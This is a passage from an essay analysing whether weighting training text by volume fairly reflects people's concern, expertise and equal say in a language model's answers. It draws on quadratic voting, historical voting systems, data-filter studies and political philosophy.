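The letters are the closest these studies come to testing volume itself. Cavaillé and colleagues counted the characters in each letter as a measure of effort, and people who had expressed stronger opinions tended to write more. That is good evidence that length can reflect concern. However, unlike people writing on the web, everyone in the experiment received the same invitation to write about the same bills, on a single occasion, and knew where the letter would go.

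A different problem arises in large elections, where the number of votes people should buy in theory is absurdly small, according to *Who Will Vote Quadratically?* (Kaplow and Kominers, 2016). Suppose a voter would gain $10,000 if her side won, and each vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result. She should buy 0.005 votes, at a cost of $0.000025. Few people would go to a polling station to spend so little. Voters would probably round up to one vote for $1, including those who care ten times as much, so the result would be close to one person, one vote.

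Some of the voters could bring this about on their own. Kaplow and Kominers imagine a million voters, of whom a quarter buy one vote each and the rest calculate precisely how many to buy. By their rough estimate, if everyone who calculates stands to gain $10,000, those 750,000 people would cast about 30,000 votes, against 250,000 from the others. They also suspect that many people would just spend more when they cared more. Someone who cared ten times as much would then spend ten times as much and get only about three times the votes.

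The evidence supports quadratic voting as a way to measure concern in surveys, where people divide a fixed number of credits among a list of questions. How it would perform in a national election is much less certain.

### Does everyone have the same budget?

The simple version of the theory of quadratic voting assumes that each additional vote adds the same amount to a person's chance of winning, which Casella and Sanchez note is unlikely to hold in general. Text fits this assumption better than elections do, because a model's output works like a random ballot, at least until one author dominates the subject.

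Time is also a fairer basis for influence than money, because everyone has the same 24 hours in a day. But people differ in how much of that time is free. A nurse with two children may have one free hour a day, while a retired neighbour has ten.

Posner and Weyl describe an ancient system that resembles volume weighting. The Spartan assembly voted by shouting, and judges shut in a nearby house, who could hear the crowd but not see it, decided which shout was louder. A passionate minority could outshout a larger group that did not much care. This worked partly because people's voices are roughly equally loud, so no Spartan could shout 10,000 times as loudly as his neighbour.

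Free time doesn't vary by a factor of 10,000 either. If the retired neighbour has ten times as many free hours as the nurse, that alone lets him write at most ten times as much. So people who do their own writing don't have equal budgets of time, but the inequality is limited. A company that hires writers can buy as many hours as it can pay for.

There is even a case for unequal budgets. Casella and Sanchez show that with equal credits, the number of votes a person puts on a question reflects how much they care about it relative to their other concerns. A resident who is mildly interested in everything therefore has as much total influence as one who cares deeply about everything. Defenders of volume weighting can argue that the second resident should have more influence, and that counting text gives it to her. But they would have to show that she writes more because she cares more, since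 people with more free time will also write more.

Quadratic voting in dollars also compensates people who care less, because they get a share of what the others spend. Chloe gets no such compensation when Ana gives up her evenings to write about the bypass.

### Does the thousandth post cost more than the first?

Within one evening, each extra post probably requires a greater sacrifice than the last. The first takes ten minutes that Ana would have wasted anyway, and the tenth takes time from her sleep. Over several years, the effort per post may well fall. By her thousandth post, Ana has an account, knows the planning documents by heart, and can reuse her old arguments. For someone who has never written to a council, the first letter may be the hardest.

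If the effort per post rises only slightly as someone writes more, writing may resemble the bottom row of the table, where *v* votes cost *v*<sup>1.25</sup>. The cost of one more vote then doubles only when the number of votes rises sixteenfold, so Ana would write 10,000 times as much as Chloe if she cared ten times as much. This helps the defence by showing that huge differences in output are compatible with believable differences in concern, and that the person who writes more may still care more. But it also weakens the defence, because Ana's influence over the model, relative to Chloe's, would be 1,000 times her relative concern.

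If each post takes less effort than the one before, the pattern is closer to cumulative voting, where each extra vote uses the same number of points. People either stay silent or keep posting until they run out of time. The Reddit figures look a little like this, with many people commenting once and a few commenting constantly, but many other explanations would fit them too.

The effort of getting started can distort the result even when the price is exactly quadratic. Kaplow and Kominers model quadratic voting when turning up takes time and trouble and people vote only to win. People who care more are more likely to turn up, because they gain more from being able to buy votes, and they also buy more votes. In the model, turnout rises with the square of concern and each voter's purchase rises in proportion to concern, so total votes rise with the cube of concern.

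The same steps apply to writing. With *w* = *u*/*c*, the net benefit of writing is *u*²/2*c*. Suppose the effort of starting is spread evenly across people and is too much for most of them. If one group cares ten times as much as another, it has 100 times the proportion of writers, and each writes ten times as much. The group therefore writes 1,000 times as much text per head, the cube of the difference in how much they care. Kaplow and Kominers doubt that the cube matters much in real elections, because most voters turn out from duty or for other reasons unrelated to winning. For the same reason, the cube probably overstates the difference in how much text groups write online.

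Each additional word of machine-written text costs almost nothing, so, as in the park example, the result no longer reflects how much anyone cares.

A developer could apply quadratic voting by treating words as credits and giving each person votes equal to the square root of their word count. Ana's million words would then count as 1,000 votes and Ben's 10,000 words as 100. Ordinary training instead counts every word in full.

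### What does a writer give up?

In the survey by Cavaillé and colleagues, ten votes on abortion would have used all 100 credits, leaving none for the other nine issues. Three votes on every issue would have used 90, so nobody could cast many votes on all of them. In *Quadratic Voting*, RadicalxChange, a group that campaigns for the system, compares the credits to a fixed amount of voice, so shouting about one issue leaves a person with less for the rest.

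Text in a training corpus isn't rationed this way. Ben can write another 10,000 words about the bypass without reducing the weight of his words about cycling. Someone who posts constantly about whatever is in the news has a lot of influence on all those issues, including ones that hardly affect them. Posner and Weyl make a similar objection to weighted voting in companies. A shareholder with 51% of the votes can use them to protect her investment, but also to force through a merger that enriches her at the other owners' expense.

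A defender can reply that time limits Ben's influence if he writes for a set number of hours a week, since an hour spent writing about the bypass can't also be spent on cycling. But he can also take the extra hour from television, and then he gains influence over the bypass without losing any elsewhere. A vote is informative because the voter has to give up influence on one public question to gain it on another, whereas a writer often gives up something unrelated to public questions.

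### Can people vote without knowing it?

Voters know what question their votes will decide, but most people whose writing is in a corpus did not know they were influencing a model. The derivation of *v* = *u*/2 assumes that people compare the price of a vote with what the extra influence is worth to them. Someone who posted about the bypass in 2009 could not have made that comparison for a model's answers, so such text does not meet this condition.

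Defenders can argue that this is an advantage. People who don't know about an election have no reason to exaggerate to win it, and the main reason to charge for votes is to discourage exaggeration. A diary entry from 2009 about lying awake because of lorries may be more honest than anything its author would write to a council, or to an AI company that had promised to listen.

Even an honest diary needs a careful reader, though, and volume weighting simply gives the longer diary more influence.

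The advantage is also shrinking. Gwern and Cowen already write with language models in mind, and companies have obvious reasons to do the same. Most authors don't know that their text will influence a model. Those who do can write more for that purpose, which gives them an unfair advantage, as if only one side's supporters knew the date of a referendum.

### For, against or neither

Every vote on the bypass is for or against it, but much of the text about it takes no side. A corpus might contain a table of traffic counts, a notice of road closures and a surveyor's report on drainage. Even for the letters in the survey experiment, a character count wasn't enough, because it measured how much effort people made and not which side they took.

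The difference in how neutral text is treated is the easiest to defend. If a surveyor writes a drainage report but never writes anything like "The bypass would be a ...", the report has almost no effect on whether a model completes that sentence with "mistake" or "blessing". The surveyor has in effect abstained on the bypass, while still influencing the model's output about drains.

Quotation is more awkward, because it can count for the side the writer opposes. Suppose Ana quotes the council leader's line "The bypass would be a blessing" in fifty different posts, each time to attack it. A model trained on those posts may learn to predict the attack as well as the quotation. But when the context contains only the words "The bypass would be a", each of the fifty quotations makes "blessing" a little more likely to come next.

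## Does it favour people with literacy, leisure and connections?

Ana adds the council leader's words to the corpus when she quotes him, but she can't quote neighbours who never learned to write or who have no internet connection, because they have posted nothing.

The arguments from expertise and effort both work only if people who know or care about something can write about it. Critics can object that this takes schooling, an internet connection and free time, which are all easier to get with money. On this view, volume weighting is like a voting system that gives richer people more influence, even though nobody buys a vote.

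Suppose a lawyer's daughter grows up with books, a laptop and a quiet room, and has written half a million words online by the age of forty, while a farm labourer's daughter who left school at nine has written none. If a model's default answer about farm wages resembles the first woman's view, the reason may be her childhood rather than her knowledge of farms or concern about them.

### Who can write for the web?

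About 88% of the world's adults are literate, according to UNESCO figures in *60 years on, global literacy reaches 88%* (Banerjee, 2026). At least 739 million adults lack basic literacy, and almost two-thirds of them are women. The literacy rate is 98.7% in Europe and North America and 68.5% in sub-Saharan Africa.

*Literacy rates among adults* (Our World in Data, 2026) counts people as literate if they can read and write a simple sentence about their daily life. Someone could meet that standard and still be unable to fill in a job application, let alone write a page about a bypass.

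Many people in rich countries find writing hard too. In *Adult Literacy Is Mysteriously Declining Across Many High-Income Countries*, Das, Dhuldhoya and Sager (2026) put the number of functionally illiterate adults in the United States at 57 million, or 28%. Most can read to some extent, but they struggle with everyday written tasks such as processing information on a form or following detailed directions for a medicine.

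People who can write also need a way to publish. The ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people use the internet and 2 billion do not (ITU, 2026). The gap in internet use is much larger between some groups than others.

| Better-connected group | Share online | Less-connected group | Share online | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income countries | 93% | Low-income countries | 32% | 2.9 |
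| Urban residents | 82% | Rural residents | 63% | 1.3 |
| People aged 15 to 24 | 86% | Everyone else | 74% | 1.2 |
| Men | 79% | Women | 74% | 1.1 |

If everyone online wrote the same amount, the last column would also give the ratio of text per head. The average person in a high-income country would then have about three times the weight of the average person in a low-income one. This inequality is serious, but far smaller than the factor of 10,000 between Ana and Chloe, who are both online. Internet access explains why some people have no weight, but it explains much less about why a few people have so much.

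Money is probably a large part of why people are offline. About 97% of the world's population lives within reach of at least a 3G mobile network, so people outside that range make up at most about one in eight of those who don't use the internet. The rest have a signal but lack a device, the skills, the money for a data plan, or a wish to go online. In the least developed countries, the median price of a basic mobile data plan is 6.1% of average national income per person, about three times the 2% that ITU describes as a widely recognized affordability target.

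Free time is less closely tied to wealth. Time-use surveys, in which people record how they spent a day, do not generally show that the rich have the most leisure. In wealthy countries, many people in well-paid jobs work long hours, while retired and unemployed people have more time to themselves. The surveys do generally show that women have less leisure than men, largely because they do more housework and childcare.

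Some people can write more than others in an hour of free time. A cleaner and an accountant may both have two free hours in the evening, but the accountant has a keyboard and has spent the day writing emails, while the cleaner has only a phone and last wrote a full page at school.

Language is another barrier, and it can affect even people who have literacy, internet access and free time. Many of the world's roughly 7,000 languages are mainly spoken, and their speakers often learn to write in a different language, such as French or Hindi. A market trader might argue about the new road every day in her own language but write only to the tax office, in French, so a corpus could include her letters but would miss her arguments about the road.

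English is by far the most common language in the Common Crawl web archive. But the language of a prompt is part of its context, so if the trader posted in her own language, she would have a lot of weight when someone asked a question in it. This advantage is one reason Gwern recommends writing in a rare language. However, a model has little text from which to learn such a language, and the trader would still have almost no weight when someone asked about the road in English.

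### Which pages do developers keep?

Much of the web is spam, code or repeated boilerplate, so developers use quality filters, programs that score each page and remove low-scoring pages or reduce their share of the training data. These filters make a second selection, among people who have already got their words online.

The filter for GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, was a program trained to distinguish a random sample of Common Crawl from a collection of Wikipedia articles, books and web pages that had been popular on Reddit. It gave higher scores to pages that more closely resembled the collection.

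The result depends on who wrote the text that serves as the standard. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) cites research showing that Wikipedia had a persistent shortage of women among its editors, and that its editors were less likely to come from rural areas. It also cites figures for Reddit, whose users' links determined which web pages counted as popular. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were male and 59% were between 18 and 29. Both sites may have changed since then, but these findings describe the period in which people wrote much of the text in the standard.

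Gururangan and colleagues built a copy of the GPT-3 filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. They could match each school to census data on its area, which is impossible for most text on the web. Newspapers from bigger schools and from wealthier, more educated and more urban places scored higher.

Each effect was small on its own. The average score was one percentage point higher where local homes were worth twice as much, or where the share of adults with a degree was 17 points higher. But the effects add up. By the study's estimates, articles from a school in a wholly urban county where homes cost $800,000 and 60% of adults have degrees would score about 13 points higher than articles from a school of the same size in a wholly rural county where homes cost $100,000 and 15% have degrees.

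This supports the objection only weakly. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. With the other factors held constant, public schools scored slightly higher than private ones, which would be unexpected if the differences were simply due to money.

The finding about length is more worrying for volume weighting. In a sample of 10,000 opinion articles, doubling an article's length was associated with a score 9 points higher, even after controlling for topic. Longer articles already supply more tokens, and a filter like this one also makes them more likely to be kept. Someone who writes three careful sentences about a school closure is therefore at a disadvantage on both counts compared with someone who writes three pages.

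Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in filter scores between articles from factually reliable news outlets and articles from unreliable ones, which weakens the defence that filters simply pick out the better text. The filter was measuring something closer to subject and style. Essays by people learning English got very different scores depending on which question they answered, and examiners' grades made little difference.

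In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested ten filters on a much broader sample. They found 10.3 million websites with a page describing whoever ran the site, took another page from each, and checked which of these pages the filters would remove. All five filters that used a model to judge quality gave lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations, though the relationship was weak.

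Subject matter had a stronger effect. Using the copy of GPT-3's filter to remove only the lowest-scoring tenth of pages would remove a third of the pages by home inspectors. Keeping only the top tenth would keep 38% of the pages by news correspondents. Home inspectors are not especially poor, but their expertise is in subjects such as damp and wiring, and the standard text contains far more news than house surveys.

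Location also affected which pages were removed. One program for detecting English was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of the pages were in English but full of local names that led the program to misclassify them, and others mixed English with a second language. So a person who writes in English can still be left out of the corpus because they included a Chinese translation. However, the program removed only about 5% of all pages, so it kept most East Asian pages too.

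Other results in the same study count against the objection. Nearly all the filters kept individuals' pages more often than organizations' pages, although the researchers had expected organizations to do better because they have paid editors. One widely used set of rules removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organizations' pages. A country's economic output was also not significantly related to the scores its pages received. However, the sample leaves out anyone without a website, so it cannot be used to measure the larger exclusion that happens before filtering.

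*Hubs or Fringes* (Badoni, Chen and Wang, 2026) suggests that developers may gain something by keeping obscure text. The researchers ranked websites by how often they lie on the shortest chain of links between two other sites. Facebook, YouTube and Wikipedia are near the top, and a site with one person's daily reflections and creative writing is near the bottom. The researchers then trained models on different blends of the ranked sites and gave each model 23 tests of knowledge and reasoning.

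A model with 1.4 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) scored 41.4% on average when trained on text split evenly between central and fringe sites, and 39.8% when trained on a random sample. On questions about science and facts, training on fringe sites alone raised the score from 34.2% to 35.4%, while training on central sites alone slightly lowered it.

These gains are modest, and they almost disappeared in a smaller model. The ranking also applies to sites rather than people. A poor teenager who posts on Facebook is writing on the most central site, while a retired surgeon's blog about antique clocks is far less central. But the experiment is evidence that developers don't have to choose between a good model and a wide range of sources.

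### When does the text favour the wrong side?

Differences in how hard people find writing do the most harm when the people who struggle with it are on the same side of a question. A comparison with voting makes this precise.

Suppose a town of 100 people has to decide whether to keep its walk-in office, where clerks help residents fill in forms and pay bills, or close it and move everything online. Keeping the office would cost each of the 25 well-off residents 3 units of wellbeing in higher taxes. Each of the 75 poorer residents would gain *g* units. The office is worth keeping if the total gain is larger than the total loss:

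$$75g>25\times 3,\qquad\text{so}\qquad g>1$$

With one vote per person, the office always stays open because 75 people outnumber 25. This result is right when *g* is above 1 and wrong when it is below 1.

Quadratic voting would take account of how much each person cares. But people decide how much to spend by comparing what they would win with what the money is worth to them. Suppose a dollar matters four times as much to a poorer resident as to a well-off one. For the same gain in wellbeing, she is then willing to pay only a quarter as much and buys a quarter as many votes. If each well-off resident buys 3 votes, each poorer resident buys *g*/4, and the office stays open only if

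$$75\times\frac{g}{4}>25\times 3,\qquad\text{so}\qquad g>4$$

| Gain to each poorer resident | Total gain and loss | Best choice | Majority vote | Quadratic votes for and against | Quadratic result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.5 and 75 | Close | Keep | 9.4 and 75 | Close |
| 2 | 150 and 75 | Keep | Keep | 37.5 and 75 | Close |
| 5 | 375 and 75 | Keep | Keep | 93.8 and 75 | Keep |

When *g* is between 1 and 4, majority rule makes the right choice and quadratic voting makes the wrong one; when *g* is below 1, the reverse is true. The case against quadratic voting depends on the rich and the poor wanting different things. If they had the same mix of views, the difference in what money is worth to them would cancel out, and quadratic voting would do better than majority rule because it takes account of how strongly people feel.

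The same calculation works for text if the difficulty of writing replaces the value of money. The amount a person writes is *w* = *u*/*c*, where *u* is their concern and *c* is how difficult writing is for them. Let *c* be 1 for the 25 well-off residents, who write easily, and 4 for the 75 others. Each of the 25 then writes 3 units and each of the 75 writes *g*/4, the same as the number of votes they bought.

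When *g* is 2, three-quarters of the town wants to keep the office, and that side accounts for two-thirds of the total concern but only a third of the text. A model trained on this text would favour closing the office by two to one, and at a temperature near zero it would recommend closure every time.

If one side finds writing *k* times as hard as the other, it needs *k* times as much total concern to produce half of the text. In the earlier example, where Ana worked nights and wrote in her second language, *k* was 100. People who cannot write or have no connection produce no text, however concerned they are.

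A critic of this model could fairly question whether anyone can compare one person's wellbeing with another's. But this objection doesn't help volume weighting. The argument that prolific writers deserve more influence because they care more relies on the same comparison.

The better defence is that on many questions, people who write easily have no reason to disagree with people who don't. Whether the town should repair its clock is probably one of them. The walk-in office is different, because the residents who need it most can't use a website, and the text comes from websites. Adult reading classes and shops that refuse cash raise the same difficulty. The model is most likely to be wrong on questions about the barriers that keep people from writing, and the excluded have a lot to lose on those questions.

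### Literacy tests and property votes

Old restrictions on voting are an obvious comparison. In the American South, literacy tests helped keep most Black citizens from voting for decades. Mississippi's 1890 constitution required applicants to read a section of the state constitution, understand it when it was read to them, or give a reasonable interpretation of it. A local official chose the section and judged the answer, which made it easy to pass white applicants and fail Black ones. Congress suspended such tests across much of the South in 1965 and later banned them nationwide.

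Volume weighting is morally very different from a literacy test for voters, because nobody designed it to silence a particular group and it does not take away anyone's legal right to vote. But people who can't write have no weight in the corpus, just as people who failed the test had no vote. A developer who picks the standard text for a quality filter also has a little of the discretion that officials had in judging the test, since choosing news and encyclopedia articles as the model of good writing affects whose writing is kept.

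Mill, who wanted extra votes for the educated, also thought that nobody should vote without being able to read, write and do simple arithmetic. But he said society should first put those skills within everyone's reach, and with 739 million adults still lacking basic literacy, the world has not done so. Mill's requirement was also a threshold, which a person met by learning to write a sentence, whereas someone who can write only one sentence would count for very little if people counted in proportion to their text.

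In India's first general election, in 1951 and 1952, every adult citizen could vote, though fewer than one in five Indians could read. Parties had picture symbols, such as a pair of bullocks, so voters didn't need to read the candidates' names. This shows that people who can't write can still express a political judgement if they have a method that suits them. A system that learns from text doesn't give them one.

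Property votes were closer to volume weighting in one way, because they gave some people extra influence rather than excluding others. From 1918 to 1948, a British business owner could vote once where he lived and once more where he had his premises. The inequality was small by comparison, as nobody could have 10,000 votes. But a defender of volume weighting can reasonably say that Ana's influence is less objectionable than the owner's, because she had to write to get it, while he got his second vote simply by having the premises.

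This defence is weaker when the work is easy for some and impossible for others. The labourer's daughter in the first example could not have matched the lawyer's daughter by trying harder.

### Is time fairer than money?

Defenders can accept that barriers exist but argue that they are lower than those in most of politics. A billionaire has a million times as much money as someone with $1,000 in savings, and can pass it on to his children or spend it all on one election. Time is spread more evenly and can't be saved from one year to the next. Since leisure doesn't rise steadily with income, a rule that rewards time could give a poor pensioner more influence than a busy executive.

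This is a good argument for preferring volume to campaign donations, but a weaker defence of volume on its own, because output depends on words per hour as well as hours. Suppose the executive has one free hour a day and writes 1,000 words in it, while the pensioner has five free hours but finds writing hard and manages only 100 words in each. The executive still writes twice as much. Fluency is more like money than like time, because schooling and practice build up over a lifetime and parents can pass on much of the advantage to their children.

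### Are the barriers coming down?

The ITU estimates that the share of people online rose from 74% in 2025 to 76% in 2026. Banerjee reports that adult literacy was about 81% in 2000, and that 93% of people aged 15 to 24 can now read and write. In Central and Southern Asia, the adult literacy rate rose by 13 percentage points between 1995–2004 and 2015–2024. Speech-to-text software may also help people who find it much easier to talk about a subject than to write about it.

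Literacy trends differ from place to place. According to UN DESA's *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world*, the global literacy rate rose by only two percentage points between 2015 and 2024. In sub-Saharan Africa, the rate has risen but the population has grown faster, so the number of adults who can't read rose from 196 million in 2015 to 225 million in the latest estimate. Das and colleagues say that the share of American adults who are functionally illiterate has risen from 18% to 28% in just over a decade.

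Newcomers also start far behind, because a corpus keeps old text. If a woman first goes online this year and writes as much per day as someone who has been posting for fifteen years, after a year she will have one-sixteenth as much text. If everyone gained equal access today, their shares of the archive would still take decades to become equal, unless developers gave more weight to recent writing.

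### Can other people write on their behalf?

People who can't write still appear in text. Journalists interview them, charities publish reports about them, and grandchildren post about their grandparents' problems with the council. A sentence about needing the walk-in office has the same weight in the mixture formula whether the person who needs the office wrote it or someone else wrote it for them.

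In the example with 100 residents, only seven advocates would be needed to tip the balance in favour of the office. When *g* is 2, the 25 well-off residents write 75 units against the office and the others write 37.5 in favour. If seven of the well-off residents changed sides and wrote just as much as before, there would be 58.5 units in favour and 54 against. The reply from advocacy is therefore stronger than it may first seem, at least where some fluent writers are willing to argue against their own interests.

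But people have no control over what others write on their behalf. When opponents of votes for women said that a husband would vote for the whole household, the obvious answer was that his wife might disagree with him. Similarly, a charity's report on people without internet access may stress the charity's own programme when those people would rather have a bus service. Voters can remove a representative who does this, but a farm labourer who has never heard of Common Crawl has no such power over a blogger who describes her life.

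Advocates who write on behalf of others also miss a good deal. Gururangan and colleagues note that Wikipedia has fewer editors from rural areas and tends to cover those areas less, which suggests that outsiders have not closed the gap in coverage. If outsiders reliably wrote on behalf of the missing editors, that gap should be smaller than the gap in authorship, but Gururangan and colleagues do not say whether it is.

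### Is "plutocratic" the right word?

"Plutocratic" implies that more money brings more influence at every level of income. That description fits the lowest incomes well. People in low-income countries are about a third as likely to be online as people in high-income countries, and an internet connection costs the most relative to income where people are poorest.

The objection does not fit well among people who can already write and have an internet connection, since there is little sign that the richest of them write the most. A doubling in local house prices moved the filter's score by one point, and the filters in the *AboutMe* study did not favour organizations or countries with larger economies. The enormous differences in how much Reddit users write are more likely to come from habit, free time and a taste for argument than from income.

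A model's answers do not always resemble opinion in the rich countries that supply much of the text. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) compared a model's answers with those people gave to the World Values Survey. On a question about objecting to homosexual neighbours, the model was closest to Russia and Vietnam and furthest from the Netherlands. One question to one model is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to predict a model's answers from the wealth of the people who wrote its corpus.

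Volume weighting has so far been more exclusionary than plutocratic. Poverty keeps many people from contributing text, but among those who do contribute, the most prolific have the most weight, whether or not they are rich. The charge of plutocracy is more convincing when organizations pay for text, because a company's budget then determines how much it adds to the corpus. By hiring writers or running a language model all night, a company can produce far more than a person who posts forty times a day.

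## Does each person have a claim to an equal say?

The Spartans voted by shouting while hidden judges listened, so voters needed no schooling or equipment. Plutarch's *Life of Lycurgus* describes how they replaced a member of their council of elders who had died. The candidates, all over sixty, walked silently through the assembly one at a time, in an order drawn by lot. The judges didn't know who was walking, so they noted on tablets how loud the shouting was for the first candidate, the second and so on. The candidate who got the loudest shouts won.

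When Sparta elected its elders, the hidden judges couldn't favour a friend, but they couldn't tell forty men shouting at the top of their voices from eighty mildly pleased men shouting more quietly. Aristotle called the Spartan method "childish" in his *Politics*, though he didn't mention the shouting or explain why he thought so.

Volume weighting has the same defect, since you can't tell from the amount of text on each side of a question how many people wrote it. Suppose everyone in town could write a page equally easily. Ana might still choose to write far more about the bypass than Chloe. If each person has a claim to an equal say, something would still be wrong with giving Ana 10,000 times Chloe's influence.

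### Why count people one by one?

Schwartzberg (2008), in *Shouts, murmurs, and votes*, doubts one traditional explanation for why the Greeks began counting votes, which is that counting settled disputes that might otherwise have led to civil war. If that were the reason, the Spartans should have started with the assembly, where a split could have caused large-scale violence. Instead they kept shouting in the assembly and counted votes among the elders. In 403 BC, a court of 28 elders, five senior magistrates and one of Sparta's two kings acquitted the other king, Pausanias, by 19 votes to 15.

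Schwartzberg argues that the Spartans credited each elder with exceptional judgement, so they considered each elder's verdict separately but lumped ordinary citizens' judgements together. On her account, counting a person's vote showed respect for their judgement, and ordinary citizens gained that respect only with Athenian democracy. In a later version, *Prelude* (2013), she says that a counted vote "conferred dignity" on the people making the decision.

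The history is partly guesswork. The Spartan cases date from the fifth and third centuries BC, long after counting probably began, and the evidence for early Athens is even weaker. But the idea that counting people separately shows them respect doesn't depend on who did it first.

Schwartzberg also thinks that acclamation does some things better. In democratic Athens, officials counted jurors' ballots exactly, even on juries of more than 1,500, but usually judged a show of hands in the assembly by eye. A man in the assembly could look around, see that hardly anyone agreed with him or that people he trusted were voting the other way, and change his vote on the spot. Without an exact tally, the result also looked more like the whole city's decision, which mattered when thousands of citizens then had to fight a war together. But people on the losing side might doubt whether anyone had noticed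 them.

Training a language model counts tokens exactly but doesn't count people, so it lumps them together much as the Spartan judges did. It also has few of the advantages of acclamation. Writers read one another and sometimes change their minds, but if a blogger changes her mind after opposing the bypass for ten years, all her old posts against it keep their weight, whereas an Athenian who lowered his hand stopped counting for that side. And hardly anyone thinks of a model's default answer as a decision the town made together.

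However, respecting each person's judgement may not require giving everyone the same weight. Under Mill's plural voting, officials would have counted every voter separately but given some of them six votes, so the case for an equal say needs a further argument.

### Would unequal weights put Ana above Chloe?

The philosopher Niko Kolodny holds that a procedure which gives anyone a say should give everyone an equal say. According to Wilson's (2024) review of his book *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny argues that people have a claim not to be below others in a social hierarchy, whether in power, authority or the regard they receive. If Ben had two votes and Chloe had one, Ben would have some power over Chloe that she lacked over him, and she could object to that even if he voted wisely. On this view, even if prolific writers know more or care more, that is not enough to justify giving them more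 weight.

Kolodny accepts that some inequalities of power are harmless, and he says they are less objectionable when, for example, they are brief, easy to escape or limited in scope. By these standards, Chloe's complaint against Ana is weak. Ana wrote 99% of the text about just one road, and it's hard to see that as ruling over her neighbours. She can't order Chloe to do anything, neither of them knows about the inequality, and Chloe can close the chatbot.

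The complaint is more serious if most people in town ask the same few models about most subjects. Chloe can't escape the defaults by closing her own chatbot if her neighbours and her council rely on them. Kolodny, in *Replies*, considers inequality from shared "material and symbolic frameworks" and suggests one natural remedy is to give people equal influence over those frameworks. Default answers that millions read could plausibly be part of such a framework.

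The authors in a corpus may not have a say at all, though. Kapelner (2023), in *What does it mean to have an equal say?*, compares jurors with witnesses. A witness can sway the verdict and a judge can instruct the jury, but only the jurors have a say, because their decision is the verdict. He also imagines a couple whose neighbour asks them to end a planned party early because she has to get up at five. They should consider her request, but they still make the decision.

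For Kapelner, having a say means holding a recognized role as a decision-maker. By this test, the developer has a say in the model's answers because it chooses the text and the training method, while writers have no such role in training. This limits what an equal-say objection to volume weighting can achieve, because even if every writer had the same weight, the developer would still have far more power than any of them.

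But a jury can listen to a witness for three days and believe none of the testimony, whereas in training, Ana's words affect the model's probabilities without anyone first deciding that she is right. Her role is that of a witness, but her effect is more like that of a juror with 99 of every 100 votes. And if Chloe is more like the neighbour with a request, people still owe her some consideration, however short her paragraph is.

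### Impact and influence

Writers have always had more effect on politics than people who don't write, and few democrats object to this. Ronald Dworkin, a philosopher of law, explained why with a distinction that Kapelner quotes. A person's *impact* is what their own opinion achieves, whatever other people believe, while their *influence* also includes their power to persuade others. Dworkin's principle of equality concerns impact. He held that no citizen should have less impact than another for reasons that treat their life as less important or their opinions as less worthy of respect.

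Suppose 1,000 residents hold a referendum on the bypass, with 550 in favour and 450, including Ana, against. Her blog persuades 60 supporters to switch, and the bypass loses 510 to 490. Ana's influence decides the result, but her impact is one vote, the same as Chloe's. Each of the 60 reads her arguments and could reject them. If officials counted each of her posts as a ballot, she could win without persuading anyone.

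Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, make a similar distinction. They think it is legitimate for some people to have more influence when it works through other people's judgement, as when voters think about reasons someone has given in public and accept them, but not when it comes from threats, bribes, manipulation or mere fame.

This suggests a defence of volume weighting, which is that a model's answer doesn't decide whether the town builds the road. Residents can read the answer and then cast one vote each, so Ana's text may reach them much as a newspaper column would. The comparison seems right when a user asks for the arguments and gets them.

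The defence is less convincing when the model's answer is just that the bypass is a mistake. A user who accepts that verdict is trusting the chatbot's reputation rather than weighing reasons, and cannot see that one person wrote most of the text behind it, whereas a newspaper column at least carries its author's name. The defence fails completely if the council has a model sort 3,000 letters into strong and weak objections and reads only those it labels strong, because the model's defaults then affect the outcome before any person has judged the objections.

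Brighouse and Fleurbaey also mention Thomas Christiano's view that every option should have an equal voice in public deliberation. A model could come close to this by presenting the cases for and against the bypass equally well, even if Ana had written nearly all of the text. But this gives equal treatment to options rather than people, so a view held by half the town would get no more space than one held by a single resident.

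### Should people with more at stake have more power?

Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject equal power as a general principle. They argue that power should be proportional to stakes, which they measure by how much a decision affects a person's flourishing, not just their finances. On this view, equal votes are right when stakes are roughly equal, as they may be in a national election. When stakes are unequal, hardly anyone wants equal power. If everyone should have the same say whether or not a decision affects them, people in Peru should vote on a bypass in England, and neighbours should vote on where a person lives.

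Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, defend a similar rule with an example of three people facing three decisions. Each decision affects a different person enormously and the other two only slightly, and those two want the opposite result. Suppose the large stakes are 10 units and the small ones are 1. With equal votes, each person wins two decisions worth 1 and loses the one worth 10. If votes are proportional to stakes, the person with 10 votes outvotes the other two, who have 1 each, so everyone wins the decision that matters most to them.

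Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a more general result. Let *I<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) measure how well person *i*'s interests do under option *x*, and let *f* be a function that rises more and more slowly, so that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone badly off. In a choice between *x* and *y*, give person *i* the voting weight

$$w_i=\left|f(I_i(x))-f(I_i(y))\right|$$

If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the total weight for *x* minus the total weight for *y* is

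$$\sum_i f(I_i(x))-\sum_i f(I_i(y))$$

The option with the higher total therefore always wins. Majorities also can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because the totals put all the options in a single order.

If *f* is the square root, for instance, someone whose interests would fall from 4 to 1 has a weight of 2 − 1 = 1. Someone whose interests would rise from 100 to 121 has a weight of 11 − 10 = 1. So a loss of 3 to the badly off person counts as much as a gain of 21 to the well-off person.

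One objection is that a council able to measure stakes this precisely could choose the best option without a vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey answer that people often know roughly how much a decision affects someone without knowing which option that person prefers. A council can see that a family beside the proposed road has a lot at stake without knowing whether the family dreads the noise or looks forward to a shorter drive to work.

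These arguments make a strong case against giving everyone on Earth an equal say over a local road, but they give much less support to volume weighting. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that in typical applications of their principle, strong feelings about an issue are not enough to justify extra power. So if the bypass hardly affected Ana, her share should be close to zero, even if her million words proved that she cared intensely.

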